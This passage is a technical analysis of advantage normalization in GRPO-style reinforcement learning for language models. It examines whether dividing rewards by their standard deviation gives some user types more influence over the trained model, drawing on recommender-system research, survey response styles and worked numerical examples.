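P-GRPO has the highest accuracy, and only its gain over GRPO is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result of per-cluster batch normalization to small samples, since a batch may contain few users from a rare cluster. The p-values come from a paired test over test questions, so they account for random variation in the choice of questions but not in the training run.

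The paper also reports results on MovieLens questions with four candidate films, where P-GRPO scored 65.77% and GRPO 63.79%. That gain is 2.0 points, compared with 3.8 in the table. The table's results are also for MovieLens, but its accuracies are 8 to 10 points higher, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

P-GRPO changes both the mean and the standard deviation, so comparing it with GRPO can't show which change helped. None of the baselines removes only the division by each group's standard deviation. A Dr. GRPO run would have shown how much of the gain comes from dropping that division.

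The closest substitute is a run that puts everyone in a single cluster, so it uses no information about users. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of clusters and replaced some cluster labels with random ones.

| P-GRPO run | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.7299 | 0.101 |
| Ten clusters, all labels random | 0.7203 | 0.184 |
| Ten clusters, 75% of labels random | 0.7393 | 0.187 |
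| Ten clusters, 50% of labels random | 0.7428 | 0.120 |
| Ten clusters, 25% of labels random | 0.7516 | 0.117 |
| Ten clusters, correct labels | 0.7566 | 0.113 |
| Twenty clusters | 0.7566 | 0.069 |
| Fifty clusters | 0.7409 | 0.269 |

Accuracy falls with each increase in the share of random labels, and the gain over GRPO almost disappears when all the labels are random. This is the best evidence that the clusters matter. The trend in the gap between the best and worst clusters is less clear, and the gap is hard to compare across different numbers of clusters. With fifty clusters, each has fewer test questions than with ten, so the gap would be wider by chance alone.

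The table also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. Random labels give every cluster about the same mean and standard deviation, so the run with random labels should behave much like the run with one cluster. The two differ by 1.0 point in accuracy and by 0.083 in the gap. P-GRPO reduced GRPO's gap by only 0.012, far less than the difference between those two runs, so there is little evidence that it served users more equally. The single-cluster run also had a smaller gap, 0.101, than the main P-GRPO run.

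The formula also seems unlikely to explain a gain as large as 3.6 points over random labels, unless the clusters' success rates were much further apart earlier in training. Suppose the reward was 1 for the right film and 0 otherwise, and the best and worst clusters had success rates of 78% and 65%, about as far apart as they were under GRPO. Their standard deviations would be 0.41 and 0.48, so P-GRPO would give them weights within about 15% of each other. Using a cluster's own mean instead of the overall mean would move the baseline by about 0.07 at most.

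P-GRPO also did better in text generation, according to two language models that used three different prompts to judge pairs of outputs. It won 50% to 56% of comparisons on describing the next song a user would play, and 67% to 75% on writing book reviews. The clusters in the book task were the star ratings, from 1 to 5, of the reviews to be written, so that result shows that separate statistics can help with different kinds of request, but it doesn't compare types of user.

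### Two errors from pooling users

The bound that Zhang and colleagues put on the error of pooling users comes from an exact relation. Let V_u and σ_u be the mean and spread of user u's rewards on one prompt, and let V_pool and σ_pool be the pooled values. Then, leaving out ε,

A_pool = (σ_u / σ_pool) · A_u + (V_u − V_pool) / σ_pool

Here A_u is the advantage computed from the user's own mean and spread. The added term is the baseline error, and the factor σ_u/σ_pool is the scale error. In the earlier example of two lenient and two strict users, the factor is 0.16 and the baseline error is +0.99 for a lenient user. That user's better response gets +1.15 instead of +1, and the worse one gets +0.82 instead of −1.

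P-GRPO's decomposition has the same form, with the cluster in place of the pool. Wang and colleagues call the added term a bias correction, while Zhang and colleagues treat the same kind of term as an error. When a group comes from one user and one prompt, its own mean is the better baseline, so the added term is an error.

If users are paired with responses at random, the baseline error cancels on average but the scale error remains. Pooling gives every user the same divisor, so users with wide rating scales have more influence, as they do in the centre-only update.

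Zhang and colleagues propose a method that splits the reward into two parts. Scores for general task quality go through standard GRPO, with per-group division. Scores for how well a response fits the user go through a separate calculation, based on a running mean m_u and variance v_u for each user:

baseline = max(group mean, m_u − γ√v_u)

advantage = (R − baseline) / (√v_u + ε)

Here γ is a constant that the developer chooses. The running values are exponential moving averages, which give recent rewards more weight than old ones, so they adjust to the model's improvement faster than P-GRPO's statistics do.

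In most groups, the group mean is the larger of the two values, so the method simply centres the rewards. The user's history affects the baseline only when a group does unusually badly. Suppose a user's scores have averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ is 1. The baseline can't fall below 0.7, so a group scoring 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 gets advantages of −3, −2, −3 and −2, and training discourages all four responses. Taking the maximum stops the baseline from falling too far below the user's historical average, although Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as stopping it from drifting too far above.

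For the personal scores, this method removes differences in generosity whenever the baseline is the group mean. It also removes differences in rating scale, between individuals as well as between clusters. It preserves the difference between prompts where the user cares a lot about the answer and prompts where the user hardly minds. However, the trainer needs enough rewards from each user to estimate that user's variance reliably.

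Zhang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on ETAPP, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. A language model judged the results, with these average scores:

| Version | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.7708 |
| Separate reward parts, no user history | 0.7247 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.7225 |

Splitting the reward barely improved the score without the user history. But the history sets both the baseline and the divisor, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Removing other parts of the system, such as the general-quality reward, also lowered the score to about 0.72, so the parts' contributions aren't additive. The scores are averages over tasks, so they don't show whether the method narrowed differences between users.

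### One scale for the whole batch

Scaling by user type requires a way to identify types. *REINFORCE++* (2025) avoids this by normalizing over the entire training batch. It argues that in a large batch (1,024 samples, for instance), the mean and standard deviation are close to constants, which makes the bias negligible. Dividing the advantages in every context by the same constant only changes the learning rate, which answers the objection that the division distorts the objective.

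The choice of mean matters more when rewards come from users. If the batch mean is subtracted, the advantages still depend on how generously each user rates. With equal numbers of lenient and strict users, the lenient user's two responses would get +1.15 and +0.82, the same as the pooled advantages above. Batch scaling, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation, would give +0.16 and −0.16 to the two responses from either kind of user.

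Batch scaling removes differences in how generously users rate, but keeps differences in how widely their ratings vary. Within a batch, it gives contexts the same relative weights as the centre-only update, so a user with a wide rating scale keeps 4.5 times the influence of a user with a narrow one. Contexts where the model succeeds about half the time also keep their greater influence.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these choices on math problems in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with eight responses to each of 128 prompts per batch. One training set had easy problems, mostly at grade-school level, and another had harder ones.

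Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's when both methods used the group's mean as the baseline. The paper calls the advantage clear but shows it only in training curves. It attributes the advantage to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. If that is right, a lower learning rate might have given per-group division some of the same benefit. In the curvature experiments on GSM8K, though, per-group division worked better than batch scaling.

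Batch scaling can hurt training on easy data. *Tricks or Traps?* found that training on easy problems was more stable and more effective without dividing by the batch's standard deviation. The model soon solved most of the problems, so the standard deviation fell and dividing by it enlarged every update. With 0/1 rewards, a rise in the batch's success rate from 50% to 99% makes the multiplier five times as large. The relative weights within the batch don't change, but the updates grow when the model has the least left to learn. On hard problems, where the standard deviation stayed high, leaving it out made little difference.

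### One scale for prompts of similar difficulty

A compromise is to share a standard deviation among prompts of similar difficulty. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) does this in Durian, a method for models that answer questions about images. Durian is meant to stop groups whose answers are almost all right or almost all wrong from dominating training.

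Durian sorts questions in two ways, by the visual complexity of the image and by the model's confidence in its answers. Questions at a similar level share a standard deviation. Each response gets one advantage from each sorting, and Durian combines the two.

Sharing a standard deviation across groups reduces an extreme group's large advantages only if rewards in the other groups vary enough. Suppose three groups of eight responses contain only successes and a fourth contains seven successes and one failure. Dividing by the fourth group's own standard deviation gives the failure an advantage of −2.65. If the all-success groups count towards a shared standard deviation, that standard deviation is 0.174 and the failure's advantage is −5.03.

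*Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* reports an average gain of 11.3% across five benchmarks of visual reasoning, mathematics with diagrams and visual hallucination, and says performance changed little across a wide range of settings. However, its lay summary describes the 11.3% as an improvement to the vision-language model itself. On that reading, the figure includes whatever ordinary GRPO training would have gained, so it doesn't measure the effect of sharing the standard deviation.

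Durian was not designed for user reactions, and grouping by difficulty would correct for users' rating habits only by accident. Subtracting each group's mean would still remove differences in how generously users rate. But two users who sent the same image and question would normally share a standard deviation, so the one who uses a wider range of ratings would still have more influence. Across difficulty levels, questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong would still tend to get more weight than they would without any division.

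## Whether outcome spread differs between types of user

Dividing by σ can give one type of user more weight than another only if σ differs between the types. Spread probably differs between individual users, since some people's ratings vary more than others'. Most of the evidence supports only this claim, not the much stronger one that user type explains a large part of the difference in context weight, even when the prompts and the model are the same. Much of the evidence also measures a different kind of spread from the one GRPO uses.

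### A measure of how much type explains

The context weight is 1/σ, so log σ and the log of the weight have the same variance. Logs suit the purpose because doubling σ halves the weight wherever it started. The stronger claim is then about this ratio:

between-type share = variance of the types' average log σ / variance of log σ over all contexts

The share is 0 if every type has the same average log σ, and 1 if types differ but all contexts within a type have the same σ. It excludes silent contexts because their σ is zero, and zero has no logarithm.

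We need to compute the share on the same prompts for every type of user, at the same point in training, so that differences in the prompts or the model aren't mistaken for differences between users. For example, if experts ask questions that the model gets right half the time and beginners ask questions it gets right 95% of the time, their spreads will differ even if both types would react identically to the same answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes the same problem with average scores. If men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, GPT-4 will appear to serve men worse.

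A real difference in σ between types can still explain very little of the overall variation in σ. The next table assumes that the two types are equally common and that log σ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across contexts within each type. The last column also assumes that rewards within each group are normally distributed.

| Ratio of the two types' typical spreads | Between-type share | Share measured from one group of eight per context |
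|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 32% | 27% |
| 3 | 55% | 48% |

With enough data, a researcher could be certain that one user type's outcome spread is 10% larger than another's, but user type would still explain less than 1% of the differences in weight.

### What groups of eight responses hide

The last column is lower because eight rewards give only a rough estimate of σ. With normally distributed rewards, the estimate of log σ has a standard error of 0.29, so the estimate of σ is commonly too high or too low by a factor of about 1.3. These errors lower the share because they add variance within types but not between them.

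The blurring is worse with 0/1 rewards. If the model succeeds 50% of the time in every context of one type and 95% of the time in every context of another, type explains all of the variance in log σ, and the two spreads differ by a factor of 2.29. With one group of eight from each context, about two-thirds of the groups from the 95% type are silent and drop out, compared with under 1% from the 50% type. The remaining groups can have only four spreads, from 0.33 to 0.5. The typical spread is 0.35 for the 95% type and 0.47 for the 50% type, a ratio of 1.34, and the measured share of variance explained by type is 60% instead of 100%.

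For graded rewards, a researcher can correct for the error in estimating log σ by sampling two groups in each context. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the covariance between the estimates reflects only real differences in log σ. For 0/1 rewards, larger groups are the better remedy, because small groups that contain both 0s and 1s always overstate a small spread, and sampling a second group doesn't correct this.

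The trainer divides by the measured σ, so the share calculated from it, though blurred, does describe the weights in that run. It would be a mistake to treat that share as a fact about users.

### What base rates imply

When rewards are 0 or 1, differences in success rate alone can produce differences in spread. If the model succeeds at the same rate p in every context of a user type, that type's spread is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.22 at p = 0.95. Types with different success rates therefore have different spreads, unless their rates are equally far from 0.5. For example, lenient users who approve of 80% of responses and strict users who approve of 20% both have a spread of 0.4.

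The spread changes slowly when the success rate is near 50% and quickly when it is near 0% or 100%. Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% lowers the spread by only 2%, while raising it from 95% to 99% more than halves it. Differences in spread between types of user can therefore appear during training. For example, if one type's success rate rises from 30% to 60%, its spread goes from 0.46 to 0.49. If another type's rises from 60% to 95%, its spread falls from 0.49 to 0.22.

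A type's overall success rate is not enough to work out its spread if the rate varies between contexts. For a type with overall rate p̄,

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) within contexts + variance of p between contexts

GRPO divides by the spread within a context, so only the first term on the right matters. User types with different base rates are likely to differ in this spread, but they don't have to. Suppose the model gets half of one type's questions right 5% of the time and the other half right 95% of the time. The overall rate for that type is 50%, but the spread in every context is 0.22, the same as for a type with a 95% rate throughout. The between-type share is therefore zero, despite the difference in base rates.

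The reward's units also matter. The reward is often a reward model's predicted probability, such as the chance that the user will return, rather than an observed 0 or 1. Suppose the model computes the log odds of success as the sum of a user term and a response term, and the response term has a standard deviation of 0.4 within a group. A small change in log odds changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much.

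| Reward | Spread at p = 0.5 | Spread at p = 0.95 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome, 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| Predicted probability | 0.10 | 0.019 | 5.3 |
| Predicted log odds | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the rewards are predicted probabilities, dividing by the standard deviation would give users with a 95% base rate 5.3 times the weight of users with a 50% base rate, whereas with log odds both would get the same weight. Both rewards express the same assessment of the responses in different units, so part of any difference between user types may come from a choice of units that the developer made for other reasons.

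### Spread across many items

Recommender systems have the longest record of individual ratings. *An Algorithmic Framework for Performing Collaborative Filtering* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 1999) tested ways of predicting a user's rating of a film from the ratings of similar users. A follow-up, *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2002), also tested such methods, using 100,000 1-to-5 ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. It compared raw ratings with ratings centred on each user's mean, and with z-scores, which are centred in the same way and then divided by each user's standard deviation.

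Across 404 versions of the algorithm, centring was clearly better than using raw ratings, and z-scores were only slightly better than centring, a gain that Herlocker and colleagues did not count as significant. In two similar runs, the average error was about 0.751 stars with centring and 0.747 with z-scores. When they predicted the same film ratings by averaging over all users instead of similar ones, z-scores did slightly worse, with an error of 0.790 against 0.784 for centring. They conclude that users differ mainly in how high or low their ratings are overall.

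This is evidence that generosity matters more than scale width for predicting film ratings, but it is weaker evidence that widths are similar. Some users had as few as ten ratings left after the researchers held ten back for testing, and a standard deviation from ten ratings is often off by a quarter. Dividing by it could cancel much of the benefit of correcting a real difference in width. *Trust your neighbors* (2021), a survey of these methods, reports that a later analysis found larger benefits from z-scores. It describes them as particularly useful when the scale is continuous or has many steps, as with a reward model's output.

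*Flatter is better* (2019) describes how some users rate over the full scale while others use only a small part of it, most often the top. This is partly because ratings can't go past the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a user with an average of 3 can have a standard deviation of up to 2, but a user with an average of 4.8 can have one of at most 0.87. Centring removes the second user's generosity from the advantages, but dividing by a small standard deviation may still give that user a larger context weight.

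All of these figures describe spread across many items, so they are only indirect evidence about GRPO. A user's standard deviation over a hundred films depends on which films they chose to watch. *Trust your neighbors* gives the example of a customer who gives every purchase the top rating. That customer might be easy to please, or might buy only things that are sure to be good. The user's selectivity has much less effect in a GRPO group, because the model writes all the responses. *Is the crowd's wisdom biased?* (2009) plots each user's average rating against their standard deviation for Amazon and another online community. This can help show whether generous raters have a wider or narrower spread, but those standard deviations also cover everything a person rated.

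A narrow range of ratings may also reflect what a user really thinks. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people rated how likely events were, and the researchers chose not to use z-scores. Participants had received instructions and feedback on the scale, so the researchers treated differences in how they used it as differences in judgement. Such training makes it less likely that differences in spread come from habits in using the scale, but users of a deployed chatbot don't receive it.

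### Extreme and midpoint response styles

Survey researchers call a tendency to choose the ends of a scale, whatever the question, an extreme response style, and a tendency to choose the middle a midpoint style. They compare these styles between individuals and between countries. If such a style carried over to rating a chatbot, spread could depend on a user's nationality or culture.

The effect on a GRPO group would depend on the responses. For example, an extreme rater might give a 1 to anything bad and a 5 to anything decent or better, while a midpoint rater might give 2 for bad, 3 for decent and 4 for good.

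| Responses in the group | Extreme rater | Spread | Midpoint rater | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad, two good | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1 |
| Two decent, two good | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.5 |

While the model still writes some bad responses, the extreme rater's spread is twice the midpoint rater's. Once all the responses are decent, the extreme rater's groups have no spread and give no training signal, while the midpoint rater's groups still provide one. A survey of response style across dozens of unrelated questions would correctly show that the extreme rater uses the ends of the scale more, but a developer couldn't tell from it which rater would have the larger spread at a given stage of training.

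### Models that estimate each person's variance

A standard mixed-effects model gives each person their own average but assumes that everyone's measurements vary equally around it. Hedeker and colleagues developed an extension, the mixed-effects location-scale model, that gives each person their own variance as well. In the notation of *Putting the individual into reliability*, which applies it to reaction times, measurement j for person i is

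y_ij = β₀ + u₀ᵢ + ε_ij

variance of ε_ij = exp(η₀ + u₁ᵢ)

Here u₀ᵢ is how far the person's average is from the overall average β₀, and u₁ᵢ is how far the log of their variance is from the typical value η₀. The exponential keeps the variance positive. The model estimates the variance of u₁ across people. Dividing that by four gives the variance of log σ, because log σ is half the log of the variance. For example, if u₁ had a variance of 0.5, a person one standard deviation above the average u₁ would have about twice the spread of a person one standard deviation below it.

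This is close to the measure needed to test the claim about user types. *Fast Estimation and Valid Statistical Inference for Mixed-Effect Location-Scale Models* describes a version in which a person's known characteristics can also predict the variance. A researcher could include user type as one of those characteristics, add a term for each prompt, and estimate how much of the variation in log σ comes from user type, from differences between users of the same type, and from prompts.

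A person's raw variance is unreliable when it comes from a few observations. According to *Modeling intraindividual means and variances from ecological momentary assessment data*, the location-scale model reduces this problem by using data from the whole population to pull each person's estimate towards the overall average. GRPO makes no such adjustment and divides by the raw standard deviation of the eight rewards in each group.

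Existing applications can't supply the missing number because the variance in their data measures how much a person's state changes over time. Ecological momentary assessment asks people to report on themselves repeatedly in daily life, and *A Latent Variable Mixed-Effects Location Scale Model* uses daily diaries. Someone whose mood varies a lot from day to day doesn't necessarily rate four answers to one question further apart than anyone else does.

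### Several responses to one prompt, rated by one person

Of the data discussed here, PRISM comes closest to measuring how outcome spread differs between types of user. Participants rated up to four replies to each of their opening prompts, so the standard deviation of the ratings can be calculated for each prompt and compared across participants' demographics, stated preferences and familiarity with language models. PRISM's published analyses cover the topics people raise, the models they prefer and how satisfied different groups would be with a given model, but not how the spread of ratings varies between types of user.

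The data are probably sufficient to answer that question. A balanced subset contains 6,669 conversations by 1,246 people, or about five opening prompts each. Four ratings give a very noisy σ for any single prompt, but the noise averages out over thousands of prompts. By a rough calculation, comparing two equal groups of participants could detect a difference of 5% to 10% in typical spread. That is more than sensitive enough to find a difference that matters, since under the first table's assumptions even a 50% difference explains only 14% of the variance.

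Controlling for the prompt is harder because participants wrote their own. In PRISM, what people discussed depended partly on who they were. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did. But the topics overlapped a lot. When similar prompts were grouped, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One group of prompts about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People still preferred different replies to the same prompt, but this difference in tastes doesn't show that outcome spread also differs.

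The opening replies also came from up to four different models, so they probably varied more in quality than responses from a single model would. *PRISM-X* explains that the participant's highest-rated model took over the rest of the conversation, and that the participant rated two randomly sampled responses from it at each turn. Each of these later pairs is almost a GRPO group of two, with one person, one context and one model. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so each had more than two such pairs on average. However, the participant had already chosen the model as the best of up to four, so generous raters may have had little room left at the top of the scale. The difference between two ratings is also a very rough estimate of spread.

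### When the reward model has little data on a type

Reward models trained on deployment outcomes can create differences in spread between user types that don't exist in the users' actual outcomes. If a type is rare, the training data contain little evidence about which responses suit it. A predictor that minimizes squared error should then stay close to the average, so its predictions for that type would have a small spread. Dividing by that spread would make the rare type's advantages as large as those of common types, whose predictions are better supported. This is an inference from how such predictors work, not a measured result.

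A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the true values of the responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 for every type of user. The reward model learns each value from n ratings by users of that type, and each rating has noise with variance 100. The best prediction is then the prior mean plus n/(n + 100) times the difference between the average rating and the prior mean.

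| | Common type, n = 10,000 | Rare type, n = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Spread of predictions | 0.995 | 0.447 |
| Context weight | 1.01 | 2.24 |
| Average true difference behind a predicted difference of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average true difference behind an advantage difference of 1 | 0.995 | 0.447 |

Before the division, a predicted difference of a given size corresponds to the same difference in what users would actually like, whichever type they are. The predicted differences are smaller for the rare type because the evidence is weaker. The division gives both types' predictions the same spread, so a given difference in advantage now corresponds to less than half as large a difference in what users would actually like for the rare type as for the common type.

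The effect shrinks if tastes overlap, because a reward model with little data on one type can use what it has learned from the others. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in true values is common to all types, and the reward model has learned that part fully. The rare type's spread is then 0.87 and the common type's is still 0.995, so the weights differ by only 14%. In that case the main risk is that the reward model predicts the majority's taste for the minority. Dividing by σ doesn't correct this, because the error is in which responses score highest.

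A reward model that overfits would reverse the effect. With no multiplier, the predictions for the rare type in the table would have a spread of 2.24, most of it noise, compared with 1.00 for the common type, so dividing by the standard deviation would reduce the rare type's influence. Developers therefore can't assume that scarce data lead to small spreads and would have to check the reward model they use.

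*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) applies this kind of check to items instead of users. Its reward is a learned score for how well an item suits a person with a given history. Before reinforcement learning starts, the method scores every item for a sample of users and records each item's mean and standard deviation. Subtracting the mean leaves differences in scale between items, so the method can also divide by the standard deviation, with a floor that keeps the divisor from becoming too small. A developer could do the same for user types by scoring a fixed set of responses for each type and comparing the spreads. A floor would limit how much division could magnify weak predictions for a rare type.

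*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes the closest analogy from an actual GRPO run. Dividing by each group's standard deviation could make one vote in 40 count as much as a unanimous vote. When the method instead divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 384 lists, the model trained on averaged votes kept improving. Per-group division could therefore magnify weakly supported differences, but the support was weak because votes on an item were split, not because data on a type of user was scarce.

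### No direct measurement in a GRPO run

A search found no GRPO runs that report σ separately for each type of user. Zhang and colleagues' derivation of the scale error holds for any spreads users might have, so it doesn't establish how much those spreads differ.

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring this difference in practice, since P-GRPO records a standard deviation for each cluster throughout training. However, they do not publish the standard deviations from their runs. They assume that the clusters' reward distributions may differ in variance, but illustrate this only with hypothetical success rates. They also write that, in a test with seven synthetic personas, the standard deviation within clusters shrinks as the personas become more alike, but they report only text-overlap scores and rewards for that test.

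Their film results allow a rough guess at the between-type share. In the earlier example based on them, the best- and worst-served clusters had standard deviations about 15% apart. Under the assumptions of the first table, two equally common types that far apart would have a between-type share of about 2%. The guess is limited because those standard deviations pool many prompts, and because the clusters reflect age, gender and occupation, which may have little to do with how someone rates.

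A developer whose reward model or simulated user takes the user's type as an input could measure this directly with fairly little compute. The developer could pick a few hundred prompts, present each one as coming from every type, and sample two groups of responses each time from the same version of the model. Using identical prompts would control for differences between prompts, and the second group would make it possible to correct for the noise in σ if rewards are graded. Repeating the measurement at several points in training would show whether the share changes as the model improves. The result would describe the reward model or simulator, which sets the weights in training. Learning whether real users differ in the same way would require people of each type to rate several responses to the same prompts.

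## Whether the weighting shifts the model toward some users

Even if outcomes vary more for some types of user than for others, giving one type more weight doesn't necessarily make the model serve that type at the expense of the rest. That depends on what each type wants and whether one way of responding has to suit everyone. It also depends on how we compare weights, since two papers on GRPO reach opposite conclusions about whether the same kind of user gets too much weight or too little.

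### What counts as an equal improvement

The argument for Dr. GRPO is that GRPO gives too much weight to contexts with success rates near 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues, who proposed P-GRPO, argue that users with such success rates get too little weight. If the model succeeds 95% of the time with one user and 50% of the time with another, which user GRPO favours depends on what it means for a better response to help both equally.

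Treating two users equally could mean raising the probability of success by the same amount for each, such as one percentage point. An update that only subtracts the group mean follows the gradient of the success rate, so it treats the two users alike in this sense. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the update by 4.6 for a user with a 95% success rate and by 2 for a user with a 50% success rate, which favours the first user by 2.29 to 1.

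It could also mean adding the same amount to the log odds. Adding 0.04, for example, raises a 50% success rate by 1 percentage point and a 95% rate by only 0.19. The centre-only update favours the 50% user by 5.26 to 1, and dividing by the standard deviation reduces this to 2.29 to 1.

| Update | Same gain in probability: 95% user relative to 50% user | Same gain in log odds: 50% user relative to 95% user |
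|---|---|---|
| Centre-only | 1 | 5.26 |
| With division, G = 8 | 1.33 | 3.95 |
| With division, G = 64 | 2.19 | 2.41 |
| With division, large-group limit | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The figures for groups of 8 and 64 average over every possible number of successes, using the exact sum that Bay and Yearick derive.

Wang and colleagues base their conclusion on average absolute advantages, which they take to determine the size of the update. But the update also depends on the contrast between successes and failures, which in a large group is the gradient of the log odds. Comparing advantages alone therefore assumes that the log odds would change equally for both users. The argument for Dr. GRPO is based on changes in p itself. Both calculations are correct, but on Wang and colleagues' measure, the 95% user would be even further behind without the division.

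Equal changes in log odds may better describe how people react. If a clearer answer shifts everyone's log odds of approving by a similar amount, the probability of approval rises only slightly for users who nearly always approve. A developer who wants to satisfy as many users as possible would still care about probabilities. For that developer, the smaller update for the 95% user is appropriate, because a better response raises that user's probability of approval by less.

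### When weights change what the model learns

Let g be the gradient of the expected reward in one context and w the factor by which the division multiplies it on average. Averaged over contexts, the update is

E[w · g] = E[w] · E[g] + Cov(w, g)

The product E[w] · E[g] points the same way as the centre-only update, so it affects only the speed of training. Any change in direction comes from the covariance, which is zero if all users want the same change or if weights vary for reasons unrelated to what users want. For example, lenient users might have small spreads and large weights, but if they like the same responses as everyone else, their extra weight does not shift the model toward any users.

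A difference in spread between user types is therefore not enough to shift the model. The types must also want different things. With two types that make up shares a and b of the contexts, the covariance is

Cov(w, g) = a · b · (w_A − w_B) · (g_A − g_B)

When rewards are 0 or 1, small groups limit how far the division can shift the model toward some users. With groups of eight, the average weights of two contexts differ by at most a factor of 1.43. (The weights of individual groups can differ by a factor of 1.51, but no context produces only even splits.) The weights' standard deviation is then at most 18% of their mean, so the division can reverse the update to a parameter only if users' wishes almost cancel out, meaning that the average gradient is smaller than 18% of the gradients' standard deviation. With groups of 64, the maximum factor is 4.0 and the threshold is 75%. Graded rewards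 have no such limit.

If the model can tell the two types of user apart and respond to each differently, their gradients conflict little because they mostly involve different changes to the model. Reweighting them then mostly changes which type improves first. Bay and Yearick's simulation is an extreme case because each prompt has its own parameter.

Learning speed can still affect the finished model. If a developer stops training early, the model will serve users of the type it learns more slowly less well. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model has a similar effect, because dividing by the standard deviation does not rescale the penalty. If a context had a fixed weight w and the penalty had strength β, the best policy would raise the log odds of success by w/β. A type with twice the weight would move twice as far from the reference model in log odds, even if no other users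 wanted anything different.

### Two types that want different answers

Suppose the model can't tell two types of user apart and has to choose between concise and detailed answers. Rewards are 0 or 1.

| Type | Share of contexts | Success rate, concise | Success rate, detailed | Success rate, even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 2% | 10% | 6% |

Concise answers raise A's success rate by 10 points and lower B's by 8. Starting from an even mix, the centre-only update therefore pushes towards concise answers with strength 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 and towards detailed ones with strength 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each push by its type's average weight.

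| Update | Push towards concise, from A | Push towards detailed, from B | Net direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-only | 0.060 | 0.032 | Concise |
| With division, G = 8 | 0.111 | 0.078 | Concise |
| With division, G = 16 | 0.116 | 0.101 | Concise |
| With division, G = 32 | 0.118 | 0.120 | Detailed, narrowly |
| With division, G = 64 | 0.119 | 0.129 | Detailed |
| With division, large-group limit | 0.120 | 0.135 | Detailed |

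(The centre-only row leaves out the factor (G − 1)/G, which is the same for both types.)

In the large-group limit, the mean weight is 2.88 and the mean gradient is 0.028 towards concise answers, so their product is 0.081. The covariance is −0.096, because B has the larger weight and its gradient points towards detailed answers. The product and the covariance sum to −0.015, a net gradient towards detailed answers.

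With groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't give B enough extra weight to reverse the direction. About 61% of B's groups contain no successes and produce no update. In the mixed groups, the measured standard deviation is at least 0.33, while B's true standard deviation is 0.24, so the division enlarges B's updates less than it would with the true value.

Raising the group size from 16 to 32 is therefore enough to change which users the update favours.

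The division can also change where training ends. The centre-only update increases the share of concise answers until every answer is concise, and the model then succeeds 55% of the time with A and 2% with B. With the division and very large groups, B's weight rises as its success rate falls, so training settles at about 29% concise answers, with success rates of 48% for A and 7.7% for B. Compared with the centre-only update, the overall success rate is lower, at 31.8% rather than 33.8%, but B's is nearly four times as high. With groups of 64, about a third of answers end up concise, and with groups of eight, all of them do.

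The division doesn't specifically protect badly served users, because it gives the same extra weight to users whom the model already serves very well. Suppose B's success rates were 90% with concise answers and 98% with detailed ones. In an even mix, B's success rate would be 94%, which has the same spread as 6%, so every starting push in the table would be the same. In the large-group limit, training would again move towards detailed answers. This time B's rising success rate would increase B's weight further, and training would continue until every answer was detailed, with B at 98% and A down to 45%.

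The result also depends on whether rewards are observed reactions or a reward model's predictions. Suppose B has its original rates and the reward is an accurate prediction of success that depends only on style. In an even mix of styles, the spread is then 0.05 for A and 0.04 for B. Dividing by it gives pushes of 1.2 and 0.8 in the large-group limit, a ratio of exactly 60 to 40, and this ratio is the same for any group size. Each context in effect counts equally, so the model becomes concise. With the same users and preferences, dividing observed reactions would instead favour detailed answers when groups are large.

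### Unequal influence and misplaced credit

In the concise-detailed example, each response receives the correct credit for the user who reacted to it. On average, A's groups reinforce concise answers and B's reinforce detailed ones. Dividing a group's centred rewards by the same positive number changes neither their signs nor their order, so a response that the user rated above the group's average still has a positive advantage. The division can give one user too much influence over the shared model, but it does not reverse that user's preferences.

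The average over many groups can still be wrong if a group's standard deviation depends on chance. It was wrong for forecasts of uncertain events and for star ratings in small groups, but not for independent 0/1 reactions.

User-level confounding is a different problem, in which a response gets credit for the kind of user who received it. Suppose a trainer pools ratings from people who sent the same prompt, and lenient users mostly rate chatty replies while strict users mostly rate plain ones. With the numbers from the earlier example, chatty replies average 6.8 and plain ones 3.2, and the pooled ratings have a mean of 5 and a spread of 3.

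| | Average for chatty replies | Average for plain replies |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled group, centred | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| Pooled group, after division | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Same-user groups | 0 | 0 |

Training on a group pooled across users makes the model chattier with or without the division, because the error comes from subtracting the group's mean. If each group came from one user, every reply in it would have the same rating, so the advantages would all be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

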